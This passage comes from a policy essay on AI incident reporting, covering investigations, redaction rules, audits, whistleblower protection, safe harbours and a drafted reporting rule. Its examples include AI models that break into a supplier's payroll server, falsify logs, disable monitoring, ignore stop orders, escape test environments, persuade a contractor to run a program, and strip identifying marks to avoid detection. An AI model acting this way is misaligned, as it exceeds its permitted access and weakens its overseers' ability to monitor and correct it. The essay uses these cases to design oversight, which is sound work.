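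A developer should also have to keep a secure copy of the model involved. OpenAI sensibly locked away the model that carried out most of the break-in, but this prevented the investigators from testing how it would behave in other circumstances. A regulator could allow supervised tests in a sealed environment once the immediate danger has passed.

Federal guidance may help, but it is voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes incident readiness and response practices that three federal agencies published in October, and a White House plan for a process for laboratories to report incidents. GovAI notes that the European rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

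### Who should set the limits

A good starting point is METR's practice of explaining what a report leaves out. A law could require a statement like this one for the payroll break-in:

> The investigators examined the period from 1 to 12 March. We asked them not to examine our response to the event of 2 February. We gave them 40 of the 52 relevant logs; a system reset destroyed the other 12. We removed two descriptions of the supplier's network at the supplier's request. We also removed one test score as a trade secret. The investigators say the score was important to their second conclusion.

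The statement helps readers see what to ask next without revealing secrets about the network or the score. The investigators should write the last sentence, and the developer should have no power to remove it. This remedy is easy to adopt, but it leaves the questions that the developer excluded unanswered.

The state should also get an unredacted copy. Anthropic gave METR one when METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR could then describe the redactions in the public version. Officials could also describe redactions, and could order a developer to restore text that it had no good reason to remove. But a state office with copies of every frontier developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. Officials could read the most sensitive passages, such as those describing the layout of a security system, at the developer's premises without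 taking a copy.

How long a redaction lasts should depend on what it protects. A description of an unfixed vulnerability can help an attacker immediately, so it should stay private until the vulnerability is fixed. Details that identify a victim may need protection for much longer. Wijk and colleagues similarly withheld the names of some outside services because nobody had yet publicly linked them to the incident. A training method that is a trade secret now may be common knowledge in three years, so a commercial redaction could expire after two years unless the developer justified renewing it. Some developers would routinely ask to renew every redaction, so the state would need enough staff to review the requests and refuse those that weren't justified.

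A developer has the weakest case for secrecy when the information is about its own conduct. A competitor gains little from learning that on-call staff investigated an alert on 27 June and advised that the test could continue, but this information may embarrass the developer or help someone suing it. The law could therefore allow redactions to protect security and trade secrets but not to avoid embarrassment, and require every investigation of a serious incident to cover what staff knew and decided.

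The investigator should decide the scope. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports on experts who want a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board is one possible model. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations and supply technical knowledge, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. The companies cannot send lawyers as their representatives. An investigator with this power could follow the evidence back to May, or forward to the later activity against OpenAI's own systems.

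An investigating agency could spend months on side issues while engineers who should be fixing the problem answer its questions. Creating an agency would also take time, and it would have to compete with AI companies for technical staff. Until one exists, a state could set a minimum scope for any outside investigation that a developer arranges after a serious incident: the period from the first known warning to containment, staff decisions, the adequacy of safeguards, and any similar events. The developer could ask to exclude a subject, but the state would decide, and the published report would include the request.

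These conditions might discourage developers from inviting investigators, as Wijk and colleagues feared. That is a serious objection while investigations are voluntary, because a limited inquiry is much better than none. The objection is much weaker if the law requires an investigation after certain incidents, because developers could no longer avoid the conditions by refusing to be investigated.

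## Checking reports, penalties and protection for early reporting

METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI, but its investigators still worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again. An auditor paid by the developer has more to lose. If the auditor finds a breach of the developer's safety framework, the developer can hire someone else next year, and other developers may avoid an auditor known for strictness.

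The same problem affects company accounts, credit ratings and food safety, where the firm being examined usually chooses and pays the examiner. It is hard to measure how much this distorts the results because nobody knows what an honest auditor would have found. An experiment in Gujarat, India, solved this by having someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends the readings to the factory and the state regulator. Officially, auditors could lose their certificates for false reports and could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile factory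 cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
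- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they found.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison.

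| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles that the colleges put there | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued, leaving a gap between 39% and 14%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring more honest auditors.

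Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Accurate reports probably changed behaviour mainly at the worst polluters because the regulator was more likely to act on their reports. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the factory's electricity, compared with fewer than 10% when a reading was just above the limit.

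Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory. They tested the new rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. They also note that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Inspections of company auditors

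Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors of American public companies. The board re-examines a selection of audits, much as the colleges did in Gujarat, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

In 2023 the board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% for the four largest firms. These figures don't measure how many company accounts were wrong, because the board deliberately picks many risky audits, and accounts can be correct even if the auditor checked them badly.

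Inspections seem to make auditors stricter. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that let the board's inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors open to inspection more often reported doubts about a client's survival and weaknesses in its financial controls.

But inspections work less well if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and its staff revised some of the files beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI regulator that re-checked audits would need to keep its choices secret from both the auditor and the developer.

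### What would work for AI

Repeating an AI test can be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a saved model does not change between visits. A second evaluator could run the 120 virology questions again on the same version, with the same tools and number of attempts, and compare the scores. Judgements are harder to check, because two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore suit test scores much better than opinions about risk.

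Assigning auditors at random is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and only a few organisations can examine a frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes trade associations that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The associations were opposing an audit bill, but they were right that the field lacked agreed standards and enough resources for complex audits.

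People also move between the few organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has joined Anthropic, another Cal OES, and an adviser OpenAI. These moves do not suggest their work was biased, but a strict rule against past or future ties could exclude many people who understand the subject.

An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year in such cases. An AI regulator might assign an evaluator for three years and let the developer object only on the basis of a specific conflict of interest.

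Paying evaluators from a central pool looks more practical. According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Gluck writes that New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law once it takes effect in 2027, and the Daily Herald reports that Illinois will also charge them. Either state could collect money for audits the same way. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, the pool would have $20 million, and no developer could withhold its share from an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

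A pool of well-paid AI evaluators would still need a legal right to enter, similar to that of auditors in Gujarat, where factories had to admit them or risk closure. METR investigates by invitation, so it had to accept limits on what it could examine and publish.

### Audits under the present laws

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has complied with the law. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs. Its report must describe the developer's internal controls, any material departures from the law's requirements, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

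State officials can read the full report. The public will see less, but sources differ on how much less. The California committee's analysis refers to high-level summaries of the findings, while Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* refers to redacted audit reports. A redacted report would be more useful because readers could at least see where text was missing.

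Illinois uses the same basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat, since the developer hires and pays the auditor and nobody has to repeat the audit. A vague framework will also leave even an honest auditor with little to check. The audit requirement could still help, because an auditor with access to internal records might discover that a promised test was never run.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, does not require audits. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay one "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable finding but doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient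 organisation the following year.

The July version of the bill would have created a commission to publish two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law drops the commission and the duty to publish those standards. The agency will decide who is qualified to assess a model, while each applicant proposes its own tests and measures. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify standards. The state advice of November 2026 recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, which would restore part of what was removed from the bill.

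A developer might still volunteer for an assessment, because the law makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is a sensible compromise if the audit is demanding, but if developers can choose lenient assessors, they gain evidence to show a jury at little risk. A companion law, AB 1405, will create a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

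New York requires no audit. Under Europe's Code of Practice, developers should use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception may be easy to use. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
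|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside audit** | Voluntary | None required | Yearly from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| **Who pays** | Developer | – | Developer | Developer |
| **Protection for employees in the AI law** | Some safety staff | None | From 2027 | Through the EU's general whistleblower rules |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
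| **Maximum fine as a share of $500 million in revenue** | 0.2% | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.2%, then 0.6% | At least 3% |

### Employees who report problems

Auditors discover relatively little corporate wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

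The public learned of AI incidents in 2026 from similarly varied sources. GovAI lists independent researchers, AI firms, government evaluators, and companies whose systems AI agents had breached. Employees are not on the list, although they are often the only people who could reveal an incident with no outside victim.

Exposing fraud is risky for employees. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of cases where the employee who revealed the fraud was named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. Rewards seem to encourage reporting. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may also differ in other ways that affect reporting.

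California's AI law protects employees who report problems but does not reward them. According to Gluck, a frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

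The main limit is that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

Suppose an engineer who maintains test servers notices that a model has falsified its logs, and nobody has been hurt. Preventing such incidents may not be part of the engineer's job, so the AI law might not protect them. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but falsifying the logs may not be illegal. The person best placed to know about the incident could therefore be unprotected by either law.

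New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois protections start in January 2027. The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and anyone who reports an event on the state's list of reportable incidents. Officials would then have to spend time on some trivial or mistaken reports.

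Paying employees a share of the fine would achieve little at present. Even 30% of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior engineer at a frontier developer earns in a year. A fixed payment from the state would not depend on the size of the fine, but it might tempt employees to delay reporting a small problem until it grew enough to earn the payment.

### What it costs to hide an incident

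The fines are too small to deter concealment. Dyck and colleagues later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, that only about a third of frauds at large public companies come to light. If the same were true of hidden AI incidents, the expected fine under California's law would be about $333,000 per incident. The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns that much revenue in six hours. New York's legislature originally passed fines ten times as high, before Governor Hochul negotiated changes.

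No fine under SB 53 had been announced by early December 2026. The most important enforcement action so far is the California attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI, which followed the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), and also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

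Neither claim depends on whether the incident was reportable. A developer therefore has to consider much more than the fine for failing to report, and reporting may itself lead to some of the other consequences.

Suppose the supplier has not noticed that the model entered its payroll server. Reporting the event would cost the developer $10 million in legal fees, delays and lost business. If the developer stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being found out, and would then pay the same $10 million plus the $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is therefore 20% of $11 million, or $2.2 million. The table shows how different rules would change the choice.

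| Rule | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Present fine, 20% chance of discovery | $2.2 million | $10 million |
| Fine of $45 million | $11 million | $10 million |
| 95% chance of discovery | $10.5 million | $10 million |
| Protection that limits the cost of reporting to $2 million | $2.2 million | $2 million |
| Fine of $5 million, 40% chance of discovery, cost of reporting limited to $5 million | $6 million | $5 million |

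Deterring companies from hiding problems by changing only one thing requires an extreme fine, near-certain discovery or very generous protection for early reporting. Moderate changes to all three also work. Even Europe's fine of 3% of revenue would not be enough on its own for a company with $500 million in revenue, because a $15 million fine would raise the expected cost of hiding to only $5 million.

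The example leaves out the damage that a cover-up can do. Cruise's incomplete crash report led to modest fines, but losing its permits helped end its robotaxi business. If discovery of a cover-up cost the AI developer a further $50 million in lost business, hiding the break-in would cost $12.2 million on average, more than reporting it. The power to suspend a model's release would therefore probably deter concealment more than a fine of a few million dollars. A regulator would have to use this power carefully, since suspending a widely used model would also hurt the developer's customers.

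### The economics of reporting oneself

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard argument for treating self-reporters more leniently in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine and the state catches one violator in five. The expected fine is $200,000. If violators who confess pay $199,000 instead, they do slightly better by confessing. The violation still costs them almost as much as before, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence. The state also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess.

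Robert Innes added in 1999 that a violator who reports early can also repair the damage early. This matters for AI because a supplier that learns of a break-in the same day can change its passwords, and other developers can check whether their own models behave the same way.

The fourth row of the table applies the same idea. Without protection, the developer hides the break-in and expects to lose $2.2 million, while with protection it reports the break-in and loses $2 million. Its incentive to prevent break-ins barely changes, but the state hears about every incident instead of one in five.

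This works only because the incident would probably have stayed hidden. If the supplier had already noticed the intruder and was about to announce it, the developer would expect to lose about $10 million whether or not it reported. Protection would save it $8 million, and the public would learn nothing new. The Hugging Face breach was such a case, since the victim disclosed it first. Protection should therefore normally go only to a developer that reports before an outsider discovers the event or the developer has reason to think one will.

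California also currently has little to offer developers in return for early reporting. SB 53 imposes no fine for having an incident, only for failing to report it or otherwise breaking the law. A safe harbour is a promise of reduced or no penalties for those who report in a stated way. If it only waived SB 53's fines, developers would not be protected from lawsuits or unhappy customers. To make a real difference, the state would have to keep the notice confidential, refuse to treat it as an admission, and waive any fine for breaches of the developer's framework that the notice revealed.

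### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, studies the reports and sends out warnings. It now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

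The FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who reports a violation within ten days, but only if the violation was accidental, involved no crime or crash, and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can't use the report itself to punish the person. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record that the violation occurred.

Aviation's voluntary reporting scheme is good at finding hazards but poor at measuring them, because the number of reports depends partly on how conscientious people are. Aviation therefore also requires accident reports. AI law could do the same, protecting people who report near misses without reducing the duty to report harm.

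Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. An anonymised report is hard to trace to one of several hundred thousand American pilots, but readers could often guess which of five AI developers had reported an agent with unusual abilities. The agency might have to keep confidential details to itself and send other developers only a description of the failure and how to prevent it. The aviation scheme also mainly protects individuals, who can lose their licences. An AI scheme could accept reports from engineers as well as companies, so that engineers could report without first persuading the legal department.

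### When a safe harbour becomes a shield

Airlines have a separate scheme for disclosing their own violations, and Southwest Airlines abused it in 2007. In March of that year, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft. The scheme offered leniency in return for fixing the problem at once, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several more days, on 1,451 flights, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement to Congress. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

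A developer could similarly report that its agents were breaking out of a test environment and continue the test while officials read the notice. Protection should end if the developer does not promptly stop the dangerous activity. A second official should review any decision to grant protection, since the Southwest arrangement depended on one supervisor.

Companies may also use a safe harbour to disclose only minor violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and quickly fix their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often involved paperwork. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities the agency had recently inspected were more likely to disclose violations.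 This fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a discount is attractive only if there is a realistic chance of getting caught.

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody has measured how much the fear of penalties discourages AI developers from reporting. The complaint that penalties punish candour is only partly convincing. SB 53's fines are too low to deter many reports, and the investigation and lawsuit OpenAI faced followed an incident that the victim had already made public. But a developer whose incident is still secret can reasonably fear that reporting it will bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and a small fine for concealment does not outweigh those risks.

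During a pilot, officials could compare the incidents that developers report with those that inspectors, employees and outside researchers find. If developers reported odd log entries while others found the break-ins, the safe harbour would be failing. Without independent checks, officials could easily mistake a rise in trivial reports for success.

The protection should cover the notice but not the facts in it. If a developer could make its logs unusable in court by attaching them to a report, it would have a reason to report everything just before a lawsuit. The supplier in the payroll example should still be able to obtain the logs and sue for its losses. The developer would still have some reason to stay silent, but otherwise the supplier would have to bear its losses so that the developer would report.

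## A reporting rule drafted clause by clause

Each remedy so far addresses one way of disclosing little. A legislature would have to combine them in a single text, where the wording of one clause can undo another. The rule below is an illustration that leaves out definitions, fines and appeals.

1. **Who reports.** A firm that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must follow clauses 2, 3 and 7. If the firm and its affiliates together earn more than $500 million a year, it must follow every clause.
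2. **Trigger.** The firm must report an event, whether or not it harmed anyone, if one of its frontier models (a) entered a computer or account whose owner had not agreed to it, (b) disabled its monitoring or falsified a record of its actions, or (c) kept working after an authorised person told it to stop. The firm must also report (d) any theft of a frontier model's weights, and (e) any other event that a competent safety engineer would expect the state to want to know about. A test is exempt if the firm built everything the model reached specially for that test.
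3. **First notice.** Within 72 hours of learning of an event, the firm tells the state what happened, when it happened, when the firm learned of it, which model took part, whether the event is over, and any similar events in the past year. A fuller report follows if the event affected an outsider. A firm with nothing to report in a quarter signs a statement saying so.
4. **Test plan.** Before testing a model for a danger on the state's list, the firm files a plan giving the test, the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the score that will lead to stronger safeguards. The plan must meet the state's minimum conditions.
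5. **List of tests.** The firm lists each test for these dangers on the day it begins, and later adds the result or the reason there is none. It publishes a short version of the list when it releases the model.
6. **Required fields.** For every test on the list, the report published with a model gives the score, the threshold, the number of questions and attempts, the version tested and the previous model's score. It also states whether the firm can shut the model down. The firm may answer "not tested", "withheld" or "does not apply", but may not leave a field empty.
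7. **Redactions.** The state receives the full text. In the public version, the firm states what kind of information it removed and why. The state adds a sentence on whether the missing text matters to the conclusions.
8. **Checking and revision.** Evaluators whom the state chooses and pays repeat a random sample of the tests. The state may change clauses 2, 4 and 6 once a year, after publishing a draft and its reasons. If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

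The shutdown question in clause 6 comes from amendments to SB 53 that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described that July. Clause 3 includes a signed statement because a state office that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer decided that something didn't count. It is also hard to prosecute a developer for lying when it filed nothing, and easier when it signed a false "nothing to report".

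Larkfield, an imaginary developer with $900 million in yearly revenue, obeys every word of this rule and wants to reveal as little as possible.

### Permission in the small print

On 9 March one of Larkfield's models enters a supplier's payroll server in the middle of a test and reads some files. At the end of the quarter Larkfield signs this statement:

> We have no events to report. Our models entered only computers whose owners had agreed to it.

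The supplier had agreed, in a sense. Page 19 of its contract lets Larkfield "use automated systems to access connected services", which nobody at the supplier took to mean that an AI agent could look through the salaries. The state could add a sentence to clause 2(a):

> The owner must have agreed in a separate document that names the computer or account, the task and the dates.

That covers the payroll server, but also much of what AI agents do for customers. When someone tells an agent to book a flight, the airline has signed nothing, so every such booking would be reportable. The clause therefore needs an exception for an agent that uses a customer's own account on the customer's instructions. Larkfield could then have an employee open an ordinary account at another company and start the next test from it, so the exception must exclude accounts that the firm or its staff use for testing.

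### The day the firm found out

Under the amended clause, Larkfield has to report the payroll event. On 25 March it sends this notice:

> On 9 March one of our test models read files on a supplier's payroll server. We learned of this on 23 March. The event is over. We know of no similar event in the past year.

Larkfield's monitoring software had raised an alert within minutes, and an engineer looked at it on 10 March. But under Larkfield's internal policy the company "learns" of an incident when its incident committee confirms it, and the committee meets twice a month. The same policy takes care of a similar event on 2 February, which never reached the committee. The state could amend clause 3:

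> A firm learns of an event when any employee or contractor first sees evidence of it. The notice must also give the time of the first automated alert.

The notice would now be due by 13 March and would have to mention the February event. Larkfield could fairly complain that a chat message from someone who didn't understand what they saw can start the 72 hours. It would need a place for staff to report odd events and someone on duty to read the reports, which costs money but is worth having anyway.

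The alert time causes a worse problem. Sensitive monitoring software raises many false alarms, and staff can't check them all immediately, so a careful firm's notices may show long gaps between when an alert was raised and when someone first saw it. Larkfield could shorten the gaps by making its software less sensitive. The state could require a record of every change to the settings, but someone who understood the system would still have to decide whether the new settings were reasonable.

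### Somebody else's test

In June Larkfield releases the model and publishes its short list of biological tests:

> Virology, 120 questions, version for release. Begun 3 March. 78 correct; threshold 84. We began no other biological tests.

A contractor had begun another one. It gave sixty people with no laboratory training a set of practical tasks, and those who had the model's help completed more than twice as many as the rest. The contractor told Larkfield's head of safety by phone. Larkfield's list is still accurate, because clause 5 covers only the tests that the firm itself begins. An amendment could read:

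> The list includes tests that anyone begins at the firm's request. Whoever runs such a test sends the result to the state and the firm at the same time.

Larkfield can respond by no longer making requests. It could give academics free use of the model and tell them it likes to hear about results early. The state could extend the duty to everyone with free access, but then independent researchers would have to file with a regulator, and some would stop testing. Even contractors might charge more or turn down work. The state should probably stop at contractors, because its minimum conditions for required tests already limit how much Larkfield can gain from informal ones.

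Under the original text, Larkfield could evade the rule mostly by having a lawyer reinterpret its contracts and policies. It can still evade the amended rule, but it would have to do something like open a customer account under false pretences, which would leave witnesses and look like fraud to a jury.

### An event nobody listed

In August, a Larkfield model in a closed test environment persuades a night-shift contractor to run a program for it on the contractor's own laptop. The model entered no computer without its owner's agreement. Larkfield's monitoring worked and its records are accurate. Nobody stole the model's weights or told the model to stop. Larkfield files no report, and if an official asks about the episode, it can produce an engineer who thought it was funny.

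The state could add "persuaded a person to act for it" to the list, but customers' agents routinely persuade people to do things, and the next strange event would probably involve something else. Clause 2(e) is meant to cover events like this one that the drafters did not think of, so no wording can make it precise.

Louis Kaplow analysed this kind of choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, an official or judge settles much of the content afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer for many situations in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone affected must guess what it requires and an official must decide each case. The more often a situation arises,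 the more likely a rule is to be worth writing:

number of uses at which the rule becomes cheaper = extra cost of writing it ÷ extra cost of each use of the standard

If a precise rule costs $600,000 more to prepare and saves $20,000 in lawyers' and officials' time per event, it recovers the extra cost after 30 events. Agents enter other people's computers often enough to justify a precise rule, but a model might talk a contractor into running a program only once, so writing a rule for that in advance would be wasted effort.

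A reluctant firm like Larkfield can tell from a precise rule exactly what it may leave out, whereas a standard leaves it in some doubt. But the firm can easily dispute what a standard requires, and officials would win only the clearest cases. Clause 2(e), which is a standard, will therefore bring in fewer reports from Larkfield than from a firm that wants to cooperate.

The state can improve it by publishing anonymised examples each year and by answering within two days when a firm asks whether an event counts. If the same kind of event keeps turning up, officials can add it to the list at the yearly revision. Kaplow describes a similar process in courts, where a decision under a standard can become a precedent that works like a rule in later cases.

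The table rates the evidence that each clause would block the manoeuvre it addresses.

| Clause | Manoeuvre blocked | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Who reports** | Moving a model into a small subsidiary | Weak; mostly common sense | Small firms with dangerous models escape most duties |
| **2(a)–(d). Listed events** | Waiting for harm, or calling an event minor | Moderate; several break-ins of 2026 fell outside the present definition | Reports of harmless events |
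| **2(e). Other events** | Staying silent because an event is not on the list | Weak; rests on argument | Disputes about what an engineer would expect |
| **3. First notice** | Delay and ambiguous silence | Moderate on delay; only theory supports the signed statement | Early errors; staff on duty |
| **4. Test plan** | Changing the test or threshold after seeing the score | Strong in medicine that researchers do this; moderate that registration reduces it | Slower testing; plans that go out of date |
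| **5. List of tests** | Dropping bad results | Strong in medicine; untried in AI | Material for lawsuits; more informal testing |
| **6. Required fields** | Boilerplate | Moderate; specific company filings are more useful to investors, but nobody has tried this form | Frequent updates |
| **7. Redactions** | Removing an awkward passage unnoticed | Moderate; a European drug regulator rejected most requests for secrecy | Staff to read them; a store of secrets to guard |
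| **8. Checking** | False or careless results | Strong for pollution audits, from one randomised experiment; untried in AI | Computing time; scarce evaluators |

### Where other proposals differ

The model rule follows the first two of GovAI's seven recommendations by covering near misses and models in training, testing and internal use. The other five are independent investigations of serious events, more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, rules on what data developers must keep, trials of safe harbours, and plans to fix failures, with officials following up and sharing the lessons. The model rule has no equivalent for most of these, so Larkfield could file a fully compliant notice about the payroll server without fixing the fault.

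The rule would also benefit from a way to identify agents. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in before anyone knew whose it was, and clause 3 doesn't start to run until someone at the responsible firm sees evidence. Developers could attach an identifying mark to their agents' internet traffic, though a model acting to avoid detection, or a criminal using a stolen model, might remove it.

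In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in bad policies but waiting leaves society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence for later laws while still letting firms design their own risk management. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

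The model rule gives firms less freedom than this. If the state requires ten attempts at each question and testers later find a much better method, clause 4 could keep an outdated test in use for a year. But a firm free to design its own test can design one that its model will pass. For a handful of catastrophic dangers, a slightly outdated minimum seems better than none, and firms could always test more thoroughly.

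Singer and colleagues do want public bodies to verify what firms say, but California's current law does little to provide for this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Clause 8 is mainly meant to address that problem.

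Arnold and Llerena would rely more on judgement. They want the duty to report to cover the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Clause 2(e) is close to this, but the model rule relies mainly on the list before it. Arnold and Llerena would also give an agency a narrow power to refine the definition as it learns, which would make their standard more like a rule over time. They think the deadline for many events like the Hugging Face breach could be longer than the model rule's 72 hours.

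The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects to mixing up information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. It warns that the result can be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. Clause 3 is open to this criticism. If Larkfield's model found a flaw in software that many companies use, those companies would need to know that day, and a notice to a state office might be a slow way to tell them. The form could include a field for who else needs the information and whether the firm has told them.

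The widest disagreement is over who should report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models on ordinary machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The model rule would miss an attack like this if the AI models were below its computing threshold.

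Lowering the threshold would help less than it seems to, because the maker of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with their copies. Reports would have to come from victims, hosting companies and researchers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a system in which users and victims report alongside companies. The state would then need enough staff to read these reports, many of which would be about ordinary software faults.

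### What the First Amendment allows

American courts treat a law that makes a company publish something as regulation of its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
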